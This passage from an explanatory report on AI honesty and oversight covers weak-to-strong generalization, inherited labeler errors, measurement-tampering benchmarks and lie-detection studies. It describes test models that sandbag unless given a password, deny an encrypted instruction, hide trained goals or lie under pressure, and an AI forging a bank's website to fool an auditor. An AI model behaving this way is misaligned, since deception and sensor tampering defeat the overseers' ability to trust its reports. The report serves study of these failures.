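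Some errors look random across the whole dataset but follow a pattern when grouped by who gave each answer. *REALM* (2026) points out that ordinary training treats all annotators as equally reliable, so the model learns the mistakes of the less expert ones. *REALM* instead gives each annotator *i* an expertise level *β*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1, the probability that this person's label is correct, and uses these levels in training without access to the correct labels. This should help if one investigator is careless, but it can't be expected to help with the moisture test, because every investigator who uses the test makes the same mistake, and without correct labels, agreement is the main evidence of expertise.

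### When a stronger model copies its supervisor's mistakes

Experiments show that a model rewarded for matching recorded answers often copies only some of the systematic errors in them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this by using small language models to supervise larger ones. A small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model, the student, learned from those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

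Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, an old image-recognition model, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the stronger model trained on correct labels, or about 42%. A stronger model that copied the weaker one perfectly, including its errors, would recover 0%, as the research group EleutherAI notes in a later series of such experiments.

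On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students recovered the least, usually only about 10%, when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task that mattered most to OpenAI.

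The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. It had not seen any example twice, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's answers rather than memorising individual ones. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 5 percentage points of the gap on chatbot replies and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

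Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have difficulty fitting the particular mistakes of small ones, at least from limited data. In a simplified experiment, they compared labels containing random noise with labels whose errors the student could easily reproduce. The structure of the errors strongly affected what the student learned, and errors that were harder to imitate led to better results.

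This may not carry over to human investigators. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have detailed representations of human behavior, whereas their student models may have had no ready representation of a small language model's errors. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing might learn an investigator's typical errors much more easily than GPT-2's.

Since then, researchers have proposed several explanations of why a student can beat its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into three kinds: the student can represent more than the supervisor, training restrains the student more heavily, or training stops before the student has fully learned the supervisor's errors. It also studies how the number of examples the supervisor labels affects the outcome.

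Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for simple students, such as a linear model on top of fixed features. A supervisor's average squared error has a part *I* that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part *F* that it cannot represent, and therefore filters out. The student has its own unavoidable error *A*, from whatever it can't represent about the truth:

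supervisor's error = *I* + *F*

student's error = *I* + *A*

The student is more accurate than its supervisor whenever *F* is greater than *A*. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Choosing supervisors by accuracy alone can therefore produce a much less accurate student. An insurer might prefer an investigator who makes many mistakes unrelated to the contents of the file over one who makes fewer mistakes, all about flood claims.

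A developer can't always tell from the labels alone how much of the supervisor's error a student will inherit. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which all the inputs, labels and trained students are identical and only the truth differs. The student is worse than a given supervisor in one world and better in the other. Without some correct answers, no procedure is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip at distinguishing the two worlds. The exact formulas don't apply to a large language model whose features change during training, but they suggest a reason for concern about very capable models, since a model that can represent almost any pattern will filter out little of its supervisor's error.

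Experiments with language models also suggest that the kind of error matters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained student models on labels from weaker supervisor models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their predictions differed more from the supervisor's, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. When the two models' knowledge differs, the student can learn from the supervisor's correct labels and copy fewer of its mistakes.

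Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for datasets that rely on the average rating of several models, such as the four used for VeriTaS, because averaging does not remove mistakes that all the models share.

The training method also affects copying. *ErrOPD* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to them. The researchers gave the teacher a specific error. In one family of models, students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their answers came to make it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 training steps, while students that made it in 0.05% or fewer did not. For another model, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. This fits the method, since the teacher can reinforce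 only what the student writes.

A student can learn an error from its teacher even if it never made that error before. In one test, a student often continued lists past their proper end. The teacher didn't do this, but it had a habit of stopping one item early. Training fixed the overlong lists but also taught the student to stop early. Training with a teacher that lacked this habit fixed the overlong lists without passing on anything harmful.

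Ordinary supervised training on recorded answers offers less protection against mistakes than on-policy distillation does, because it trains the model even on mistaken answers the model would never have given. The forecasting studies used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which is closer to on-policy distillation.

### Why more data can make matters worse

Burns and colleagues remark that, with unlimited data, a model trained simply to fit its supervisor's labels should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly. A short calculation, which is this report's own illustration and not a published result, shows how a dataset's size and error rate combine.

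Suppose that training chooses between two reporters, the direct translator and the simulator of the investigators, by adding up how badly each fits the data and how complicated each is. Assume that the simulator is the more complicated one and that the translator always knows the truth. The quantities are:

- *N*, the number of training examples
- *e*, the share of examples with a systematic error
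- *g*, the loss that the simulator saves on each such example by copying the error
- *C*, the extra complexity of the simulator, in the same units as the loss

Training then prefers the simulator once

*N* × *e* × *g* > *C*

With the same 99% confidence as in the example of the 1,000 nights, *g* is about 4.6. Loss is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural, and complexity can be measured in nats too, as the length of the shortest description of the reporter. Random slips drop out of the calculation because neither reporter can predict them.

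The table gives the number of examples at which training switches to the simulator if the simulator needs an extra 500 nats, and if it needs an extra 50,000. Five hundred nats is about as much information as 90 characters of computer text.

| Share of systematic errors | Extra complexity of 500 nats | Extra complexity of 50,000 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,900 | 1.09 million |
| 0.1% | 109,000 | 10.9 million |
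| 0.01% | 1.09 million | 109 million |

The outcome depends on the number of mistaken answers, not their share. With an extra complexity of 500 nats, the switch to copying the investigators always comes after about 109 mistaken answers. An insurer whose investigators make systematic errors in 1% of claims would have 50 such errors in a dataset of 5,000 claims and 200 in one of 20,000. The two datasets are equally accurate, but only the larger one contains enough errors to cause the switch.

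The insurer would probably not notice the change. If the same investigators also answered the test cases, the simulator matches their errors there too and scores better than the translator. If the insurer instead spent the money on checking every answer twice, and so had 10,000 claims with an error rate of 0.1%, it would have only ten mistaken answers. Spending on checking can conflict with the advice for small budgets in the first table, where 650 weak labels gave a more accurate model than 65 accurate answers. If 30% of those weak labels were wrong in a predictable way, they would contain 195 mistakes, so the best purchase for accuracy isn't always the best for honesty.

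The result depends heavily on *C*, which nobody knows. If the predictor already represents how investigators think, the simulator may need very little extra, and a few mistakes could be enough for training to favor it. If imitating investigators is simpler than translating, as can happen when the predictor represents the world very differently from us, training favors the simulator even with perfect answers. If the model can only partly predict a mistake, the simulator saves less than 4.6 nats on it, so the switch happens at a larger dataset.

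Real training adjusts parameters in small steps rather than calculating such a sum, and it usually stops long before finding the best possible fit. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the students' accuracy rose and then fell as they were trained on more flawed labels, roughly as the calculation predicts. The larger students that copied fewer errors fit the prediction less well, unless a small model's mistakes are unusually complicated to describe.

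### Four remedies and the evidence for them

An appendix to the 2021 report proposes, but does not test, several ways to deal with wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues start from the idea that training has a *margin of error*, meaning that if it would produce the direct translator from perfect answers, it will also do so from answers with few enough mistakes. Each proposal either reduces the number of mistakes that count or increases the number that training can tolerate. They consider dealing with wrong answers a more promising problem than making training favour the translator in the first place.

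The first remedy is to *penalise only answers that are clearly worse*. Ordinary training penalises any departure from the recorded answer, even when the investigator chose more or less arbitrarily between two reasonable ones. This favours a reporter that predicts her choices over one that reports the facts. Under the remedy, the trainers would produce an alternative to each answer the model gives. The model's answer would receive a loss of 1 if a person confidently judged it worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise.

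This method has trouble with probabilities. If the reporter gave only a 10% chance that the diamond stayed in the vault, and it did stay, nobody can say that the answer was clearly wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest having the model produce many definite versions of what happened and estimating its probabilities from those. A more serious limit is that the method does nothing about confident mistakes. An appraiser fooled by a good copy would sincerely judge "it is a copy" to be clearly worse than "it is the diamond".

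The closest experimental evidence is mixed. Burns and colleagues tried an established loss function that is more tolerant of wrong labels and found no improvement. A loss function that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels, worked much better. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It helped less or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, and Mallen and Belrose, who used smaller models, found no benefit. The method also relies on the student's initial predictions being right, which is doubtful when appearances are misleading.

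A second remedy is to *train an AI critic to raise doubts*. Before the appraiser's answer enters the dataset, the critic points out ways it might be wrong, for instance that some copies pass her test. If she is no longer sure, she records no judgment. Christiano and colleagues don't mind if this happens often, provided enough confident cases remain. They think the critic's task is fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will conclude, since it can compare the two.

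Some indirect evidence suggests that such help improves people's answers. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments in which two AI systems argued opposite sides before a judge with limited information, and the judge made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive. The evidence for leaving out doubtful cases is less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but no longer did once 70% to 80% were. A critic should identify doubtful cases better than the supervisor's own confidence does, because it can also expose mistakes that the supervisor was sure about. But leaving out the cases it identifies will also remove many of the misleading cases that investigation was meant to add.

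The third remedy is to *learn from fewer examples*. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, the investigators may have to answer all of them without a mistake. In the calculation above, cutting *N* to a tenth likewise allows ten times the error rate.

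This proposal has the most direct support of the four. Mallen and Belrose's larger models needed far fewer answers than their small one. Putting two worked examples in each prompt, so that the model recognised the task sooner, raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same money. Mallen and Belrose also tried requesting accurate answers only for the cases the model was least sure about after learning from weak labels. At 257 dollars, this gave 79% accuracy instead of 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

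None of this shows that a model that learns quickly has learned to translate. Well-informed people know the answers to the questions in MMLU, so a reporter would do equally well by predicting what such people would say. Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of learning faster could favour the simulator, particularly letting the reporter reuse the predictor's calculations, which may already include a model of how people think. They also expect the hardest cases to need a lot of data, because the translator is complicated in those cases.

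The last remedy is to *recheck the answers that have the most influence*. Taking extreme care with every answer would cost too much, but if a few mistakes determine which of the two reporters the model learns, developers may be able to find those mistakes automatically. They would take some situations in which the translator and the simulator would answer differently, and calculate how much each training example pushes the model toward one reporter's answers or the other's. They could do this with an *influence function*, which estimates how a prediction would change if a given example were missing from the training data. People would then reinvestigate the most influential examples or discard them.

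Christiano and colleagues do not test this idea, and the calculation suggests one difficulty. The 109 mistakes that change the outcome could all be of one kind and equally influential, so that none stands out. The check would probably work best on rare mistakes and early in training, before the model has learned to predict them. It also needs situations in which the two reporters disagree, which someone has to know or guess.

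Li and Cai's results support a simpler form of rechecking, at least for linear students. They consider a developer who has labels from several supervisors, plus a small number of very careful labels, and must decide how much weight to give each supervisor. The number of careful labels needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. With five investigators, an insurer would have at most four such differences to settle. Christiano and colleagues would likewise combine a small amount of extremely careful data with answers from people who might make different mistakes.

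## Does training on questions people can settle carry over to questions they cannot?

An insurer can improve its recorded answers only for claims whose facts somebody can establish. It also wants good answers about other claims, such as one for a car that has already been scrapped, or a fraud too sophisticated for any of its investigators to detect. For these, the model has to apply what it learned from the claims people could check. How well it does so depends partly on how varied the training cases were.

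### Three kinds of variety

Training cases can vary in subject matter, in difficulty, and in how appearances mislead. An insurer's files, for example, might cover cars, boats and kitchens. One fraud might take an afternoon to uncover and another might take months. One customer might inflate a repair bill, another might stage an accident, and a third might pass off an old dent as new.

Whether a model learns to report the truth or what people believe depends most on the ways appearances mislead people in its training data. Adding boats to a dataset about cars gives the model more to learn, but wherever appearances are right, the first observer's belief is still the true answer. Harder questions don't separate belief from truth either if people answer them correctly. Only misleading cases penalise a model for repeating people's beliefs, and each kind of trick penalises it only for missing that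 trick.

Suppose the vault's training data include a thousand nights when a thief swapped the diamond for glass, and none when anyone tampered with the camera. A reporter could answer correctly on all thousand nights by simulating the first observer, except that it answers "no" whenever a second stone enters the vault. Then a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera replay old footage of it. The reporter answers "yes" although the pedestal is empty, because no second stone has entered. Training on another thousand glass swaps would not correct this, because the reporter already gets those right.

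The trade-off between fit and complexity from the previous section shows why adding more kinds of trick to the data can make the direct translator simpler than a simulator of the first observer with exceptions, while adding more cases of one kind cannot. Suppose each exception takes 100 nats to describe, and the translator takes 450 nats more than the plain simulator. With one kind of trick, the simulator with its exception is simpler by 350 nats, whether the dataset has a thousand such cases or a million. With five kinds, the exceptions take 500 nats, so the translator is simpler. If an exception saves 4.6 nats per case, about 22 cases of a trick are enough to make its exception worth learning. On these invented figures, the insurer should prefer a hundred cases of each of ten tricks to a thousand cases of one.

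This kind of variety does not help rule out a system that simulates the appraiser, because such a system needs no exceptions to fit the training answers. Only tricks that fool the appraiser and that someone else later exposes would count against it.

### Christiano's proposed experiment

Experiments can test whether real models learn a list of exceptions or something more general. Christiano proposed one in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It starts with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. People then train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The model must already understand a good deal of French to predict it, so the experiment tests whether it will report what it understands.

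Christiano divides the questions into grammar, the literal meaning of words, and tone. He supposes that the trainers speak no French. They can check answers about grammar in a textbook and answers about meaning in a dictionary, but they can't judge whether a writer sounds angry or sad. They therefore train the model to answer accurately on grammar and meaning only. Bilingual people then grade its answers about tone. Because questions about tone may be harder, they would also grade a second model trained on tone, to make the comparison fair.

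Christiano expected this basic version to fail, but thought an extra step would make success much more likely. Trainers who can't tell whether an answer about tone is right can still penalise one that makes no sense, such as "*en colère* means 'angry'" in reply to a question about whether the author is angry or sad. They can also penalise answers that contradict each other or the literal meaning of the sentence. The model must then either answer questions about tone truthfully or make up convincing answers. Since it already has to be accurate about grammar and meaning, answering truthfully throughout may be the easiest thing to learn.

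| The model's answers about tone | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant or confused | Honesty fails to carry over for ordinary reasons, which researchers can study with existing models |
| Plausible but often false | The most optimistic views about honest AI face a real challenge |
| About as accurate as with training on tone | Pessimists should become more hopeful, and the main remaining worry is a model that learns to tell people what they want to hear |

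The worry in the last row would remain even if models of that time succeeded, because Christiano did not expect them to simulate their trainers, and more capable models still might. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at perhaps 50%.

The experiment uses only three to five categories, although models usually generalize better when they have seen a thousand. Christiano chose a small number because the situation he cares about has few steps. It goes from questions people can answer quickly, to those they can answer with careful thought, to those where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and finally to those people never get right. Training can cover all but the last group, so the model has few earlier steps from which to learn how to make the final one.

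His biggest concern was that the translation test might be too easy. The internet contains many honest answers to questions about French and few convincing false ones, so a model may answer honestly about French because it imitates those answers. A game such as StarCraft would be a better test if the model had read nothing about it and had learned it only by playing.

### From easy questions to hard ones

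Researchers have studied variety in difficulty more than any other kind, probably because school and university exams come with grades. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems, and trivia that requires combining several facts. They judged difficulty by measures such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

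Their measure compares three accuracies on the hard test questions:

gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

If the untrained model gets 40% right, the model trained on hard questions 50%, and the model trained on easy questions 48%, then training on easy questions has recovered 80% of the gap between the other two. This measure resembles the one for weak-to-strong generalization, but its baseline is the untrained model rather than a weaker supervisor.

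Llama-2-70b, a leading open model of 2023, usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Often its only training was eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

On a fixed labeling budget, training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label, and found that spending the same money on easy questions usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. The same was true when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. They suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, for hard questions as well as easy ones.

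Later work found less carry-over. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions and fitted a standard formula from educational testing. If a model has ability *θ* and a question has difficulty *β*, the chance of a right answer is

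P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *β*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

Training helped most on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on the harder half. On another question set, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

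The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, so the share recovered can be high even when neither kind of training helps much. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one. The two groups also mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that models often don't get wrong the questions that people consider hard. School grade and length had little or no consistent connection with their measure of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one set of mathematics problems.

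For a dataset of investigated answers, the human measure matters more, because it determines which questions people can settle. A question that thousands of models get wrong may concern something the model under test hasn't learned either. If so, its wrong answer is little evidence of whether it reports what it has learned.

More recent studies suggest that changing the form of a problem can limit how well training carries over more than changing its difficulty does. The 2026 study *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* compared the two directly. Most training methods improved results on harder problems of the same form, even when the training problems were all easy. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, results barely improved or got worse, although training in two stages helped considerably.

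*MetaLint* (2025) suggests that the instruction given in training matters. It trained a small model to find easily detected breaches of coding rules, then tested it on rules that are harder to check. The training improved results on the hard rules when each example stated the rule to look for. A model trained on the same 50,000 examples with only a general request to find problems scored zero on the hard rules under strict scoring.

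Training on a mix of easy and hard questions seems safer than training on only one kind. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models trained only on grade-school word problems, or only on very difficult mathematics, generally did worse than models trained on a wide range of difficulties. Kordi and colleagues likewise recommend a range, although they trained on only one difficulty group at a time and did not test mixtures.

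### When the sensors may be deceived

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which appearances mislead, unlike exam questions, which get harder without becoming deceptive. In *measurement tampering*, an AI system makes several measurements show a good result that the system has not achieved.

One dataset consists of short computer programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each change the list, and three commands then act as sensors, reporting how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the shininess and description sensors to always report a diamond.

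The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs use only simple actions, built from 29 templates, which never fool all the sensors. The untrusted programs can also use 76 more complicated templates. In 2,000 of the untrusted programs, all three sensors indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. The model learns from the sensor readings without being told which untrusted readings are false. It must give higher scores to programs that kept the diamond than to those that only appear to have kept it.

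The researchers measured success by the *AUROC*, here the probability that a randomly chosen real diamond gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers compared several methods with two simple baselines, one of which trained the model on the trusted cases alone.

| Dataset | How the measurements can mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|
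| Diamond in a vault | Code removes the diamond and alters the sensors | Four methods beat the baselines, and the best reached 0.93 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI forges the bank's website to fool an auditor | Three methods beat the baselines but remained far from perfect |
| Properties of a text | Unrelated edits add the features that the measurements look for | Two methods beat the baselines |
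| Correctness of a program | A wrong program passes all its tests | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The last dataset includes an ordinary example of a misleading measurement. A program that should add two numbers instead doubles the first one, but it passes both its tests because each test adds a number to itself.

The results on the stories show the risk of relying on easy cases most clearly. When Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier on the trusted stories, using a model that could already predict the auditor's findings, the AUROC fell well below 0.5, meaning the classifier tended to rank faked profits above real ones. Something that indicated success in the simple stories was more common among the frauds in the complicated ones.

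Their most consistent method used the untrusted cases as well. When a trick only partly succeeds, the sensors often disagree, for example when the vault looks shiny enough but not hard enough. The method learns the signs of tampering from such cases, then looks for them where all the sensors agree. It worked poorly on the programs with tests, probably because a partly wrong program also fails some tests without any tampering.

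Roger and colleagues also tested whether their methods could recognise new tricks in the vault by leaving a quarter of the complicated templates out of the training data. The methods did about as well on programs built from those templates. This is encouraging, but the same people had written all the templates, so the new tricks may have resembled the old ones. With weaker models, the results depended heavily on which templates were left out.

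The researchers deliberately gave the model no confirmed examples of tampering. Labeling one would require a further measurement, and they wanted methods that still work if an AI can fool that measurement too. A dataset of investigated answers does include confirmed examples, because each time the appraiser finds a glass copy she supplies a confirmed fake. For tricks she can expose, the experiments are therefore a harder test than her dataset. They more closely match the situation where she can't expose the trick, but they don't test the danger of an AI trying to avoid detection.

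### Honesty training and lie detectors

Two studies from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, come closer to Christiano's experiment because they concern what a model says and not just how it scores a case. For Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a lie is any statement that the model itself believes to be false. They tested models in five situations:

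- Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user hints at a harmful purpose.
- A model does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password.
- A model obeys an encrypted instruction but denies having one.
- A model hides the goal that its training gave it.
- A model faces pressure to lie in questions from MASK, the benchmark from the first section.

The researchers did not let any method use labelled examples from these situations. They trained the models on other conversations, in which the model was told to deceive and then answered honestly. In one, a car adviser told to play down safety problems tells a driver that a grinding brake is normal. When asked whether that was honest, it admits the advice was dangerous.

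This training raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%. Prompting the models to be completely honest raised it further, to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, had a clearly smaller effect, so the gain did not come only from models losing the ability to lie.

Results varied widely around the average. The best combination reached roughly 80% or more in three situations, but hidden goals remained difficult to bring out, with honesty training reaching 36% and prompting alone 10%. Some of the training conversations also resembled the MASK questions, so success on MASK required less generalization than success on the others.

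Wang and colleagues also used the models as lie detectors, measuring by AUROC how well each detector ranked lies above honest statements. Simply asking a model whether its own statements were false gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training and prompting together raised the average only to 0.88.

In a later study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on half of the types of lie in their data and tested them on the other half. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The lies included false statements of fact, false denials of ability, agreement with a user's mistake, and invented explanations for an answer.

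The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the question types in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely above what the same models achieved when simply asked. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and further training did not eliminate the difference.

A detector carried over best to lies that superficially resembled those it was trained on. Training on one false denial of ability helped with another, in which a model pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. We would expect roughly this from the list of exceptions for the glass diamond. A model can learn to recognize when someone claims to be unable to do something without learning to recognize when a statement contradicts what the speaker believes.

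However, combining several types of lie in the training data did not improve results on the remaining types, which counts against relying on variety. There may have been too few types to make the general rule simpler than a list of special ones, as in the calculation with five tricks. Errors in the labels may also have contributed. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model check the labels with all the relevant information, about 25% changed. The detectors may also have lacked information about why the model answered as it did, in which case no amount of training could have taught them to report the reason.

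In both Anthropic studies, training improved the detection of unfamiliar lies only slightly. Training a model to answer honestly carried over better. Wang and colleagues taught models to admit things they had been told to hide. Hopkins and colleagues taught them to classify a conversation with a single letter, which a model may be able to do using superficial clues. The models and situations also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the form of the training caused the difference in results.

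### The answers that experimenters already know

Grading these tests required known answers. Hase and colleagues used exam answer keys, and they say their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions. For the vault programs, running the code shows whether the diamond is still there. For the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the answers treated as true.

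Wang and colleagues faced a harder problem, because they also needed to know what the model believed. For the questions with a harmful purpose, they asked each one neutrally 20 times and used only those the model usually got right. The encrypted instruction gives more direct evidence, since a model that obeys an instruction must be able to read it. An overseer who couldn't read the code couldn't tell that the denial was false, but the researchers could read it because they had written the instruction.

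Such experiments can stand in for the difference between a first observer and a better-informed person. If training on third-grade questions had taught a model to answer like a bright third-grader, it would fail most college questions. Its success on them rules out that possibility, but a model that predicts a professor's answers would pass just as easily as one that reports the truth. The professor's answers are in the exam key and probably also in the text the model first learned from.

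A test with a human answer key cannot reproduce the gap between what the best-informed people believe and what is true. Roger and colleagues expect that a model asked directly about the diamond is likely to answer with what "humans think". The text that models learn from contains no examples of answers that took more than human understanding to find.

Failures are therefore easier to interpret than successes. If honesty doesn't carry over to a type of lie that was held out of training, on questions whose answers people know, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to questions nobody can settle. A success shows only that the model isn't limited to the judgment of the people who labelled its training data.

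### A test with deeper investigations

Developers can still bring the test closer to what they care about by setting aside some cases, investigating them far more deeply than the training data, and scoring the model where the deep and ordinary investigations disagree. None of the experiments above did this. In the vault example, the owner could send some stones to a laboratory. If a stone passes the appraiser's test but the laboratory finds that it is a copy, the simulator of the appraiser and the direct translator would give different answers about it, provided the predictor has inferred what happened.

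Suppose the insurer sets aside 3,000 random claims. Two ordinary investigators examine each claim separately. A special team then spends weeks on each one, analysing paint in a laboratory and interviewing witnesses again, without seeing the earlier conclusions. The model was trained only on ordinary investigations of other claims, and it answers from the original file.

The second ordinary investigator helps filter out random slips. If a single investigator slips on 2% of claims, the 3,000 contain about 60 slips. A model that predicts what investigators usually conclude would get nearly all of those claims right, and would appear more accurate than the investigators it learned from. Suppose ordinary methods also reliably give the wrong answer on 30 other claims. The model could get all 30 wrong and still match the special team on about 60 of the 90 disagreements. If two investigators slip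 independently, both will slip on only about one of the 3,000 claims. The insurer should therefore score only the claims on which both ordinary investigators agree and the special team contradicts them.

A low score on the remaining 30 or so claims could mean that the model is predicting the ordinary investigators' answers, or that the file doesn't contain enough information to do better. To tell these apart, the insurer can train a second copy of the model on the special team's answers. It would divide the 3,000 claims into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part had served as the test.

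If the second copy gets 24 of the 30 right and the original only six, the files contained useful information that training on ordinary answers did not bring out. If both get six, the test provides little evidence about honesty. Low scores for both could also mean that the second copy had too few examples to learn from, since only about 27 of the 2,700 claims in each round would show how ordinary methods go wrong.

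Thirty claims are also too few for a precise estimate. If the model agrees with the special team on 20 of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 49% to 81%. The insurer could find more disagreements for the same money by oversampling the kinds of claims most likely to mislead investigators, such as flood claims, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Choosing only claims on which the model contradicts the ordinary investigators would have the same weakness as the audits of exam keys that relied on models' answers.

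The lie-detector results suggest a stricter test. The insurer could remove every known staged accident from the training data and use some of them for testing. If the model corrects the ordinary investigators on inflated bills but not on staged accidents, it has probably learned about particular tricks. If it does about equally well on both, that is better evidence that it has learned to report what happened.

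A high score would rule out a model that simulates the ordinary investigators, but not one that predicts what a much more thorough investigation would find. Developers would also have to set aside some of the claims for a single final check. If they compared many models on the same 30 claims and kept the best, its score would partly reflect chance agreement with the special team.

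## Can perfect answers guarantee an honest model?

A model that agreed with the special team on every claim might still only be predicting what such a team would conclude. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even when all the feedback is correct. Their theorem covers a whole class of methods, whereas Christiano and colleagues had rejected proposals one at a time by inventing counterexamples.

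### A weather reporter drawn as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, which show what an AI system observes, what it decides and what earns it a reward. Their introductory example is a weather reporter. A simple version has four parts, with arrows from causes to effects:

- The weather is rainy or dry.
- A barometer reads low or high, depending on the weather.
- The system sees the barometer and reports "rain" or "dry".
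- The reward is 1 if the report matches the weather and 0 if it doesn't.

The weather and the barometer are *chance nodes*, the report is a *decision node*, and the reward is a *utility node*. Each chance node has probabilities. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the barometer reads low on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The chance of rain is then about 66% when the barometer is low and 5% when it is high. The system does best by reporting rain when the reading is low and no rain when it is high, which makes it right on 83% of days. A rule that links what the system sees to what it reports is a *policy*.

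The developers can reward the system for correctly reporting the weather outside their window, because that weather is *observable* to them. The weather on a mountain top that nobody visits is *latent*, meaning hidden from the developers, so they can't base the reward directly on it. They can only reward reports that match something they do see, such as the picture from a distant camera.

### Training strategies and capable agents

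A *training strategy* has three components. The first is a rule for the reward, which may use only what the developers observe. The second is a procedure for collecting data, in which the developers choose some circumstances, let the system answer, and record what they see. The third is an algorithm that turns an untrained system and the data into a trained one. Training on investigated answers fits this description because the developers can observe what the investigators wrote down.

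Friedl and colleagues treat an *agent* as something that picks a policy for each set of circumstances. An agent is *robustly capable* on a range of circumstances if it picks the best policy in every one of them. If the barometer jams at "low", the best policy is to report "dry" every day, which is right 70% of the time. An agent that kept reporting rain would be right only 30% of the time, so it would not be robustly capable on a range that includes jammed barometers.

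This standard is demanding. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt, two of the theorem's five authors, showed that an agent that does well under enough changes of this kind must have learned how its environment works. Friedl and colleagues can therefore assume that a very capable agent has a nearly correct picture of the world.

### Two honest referees

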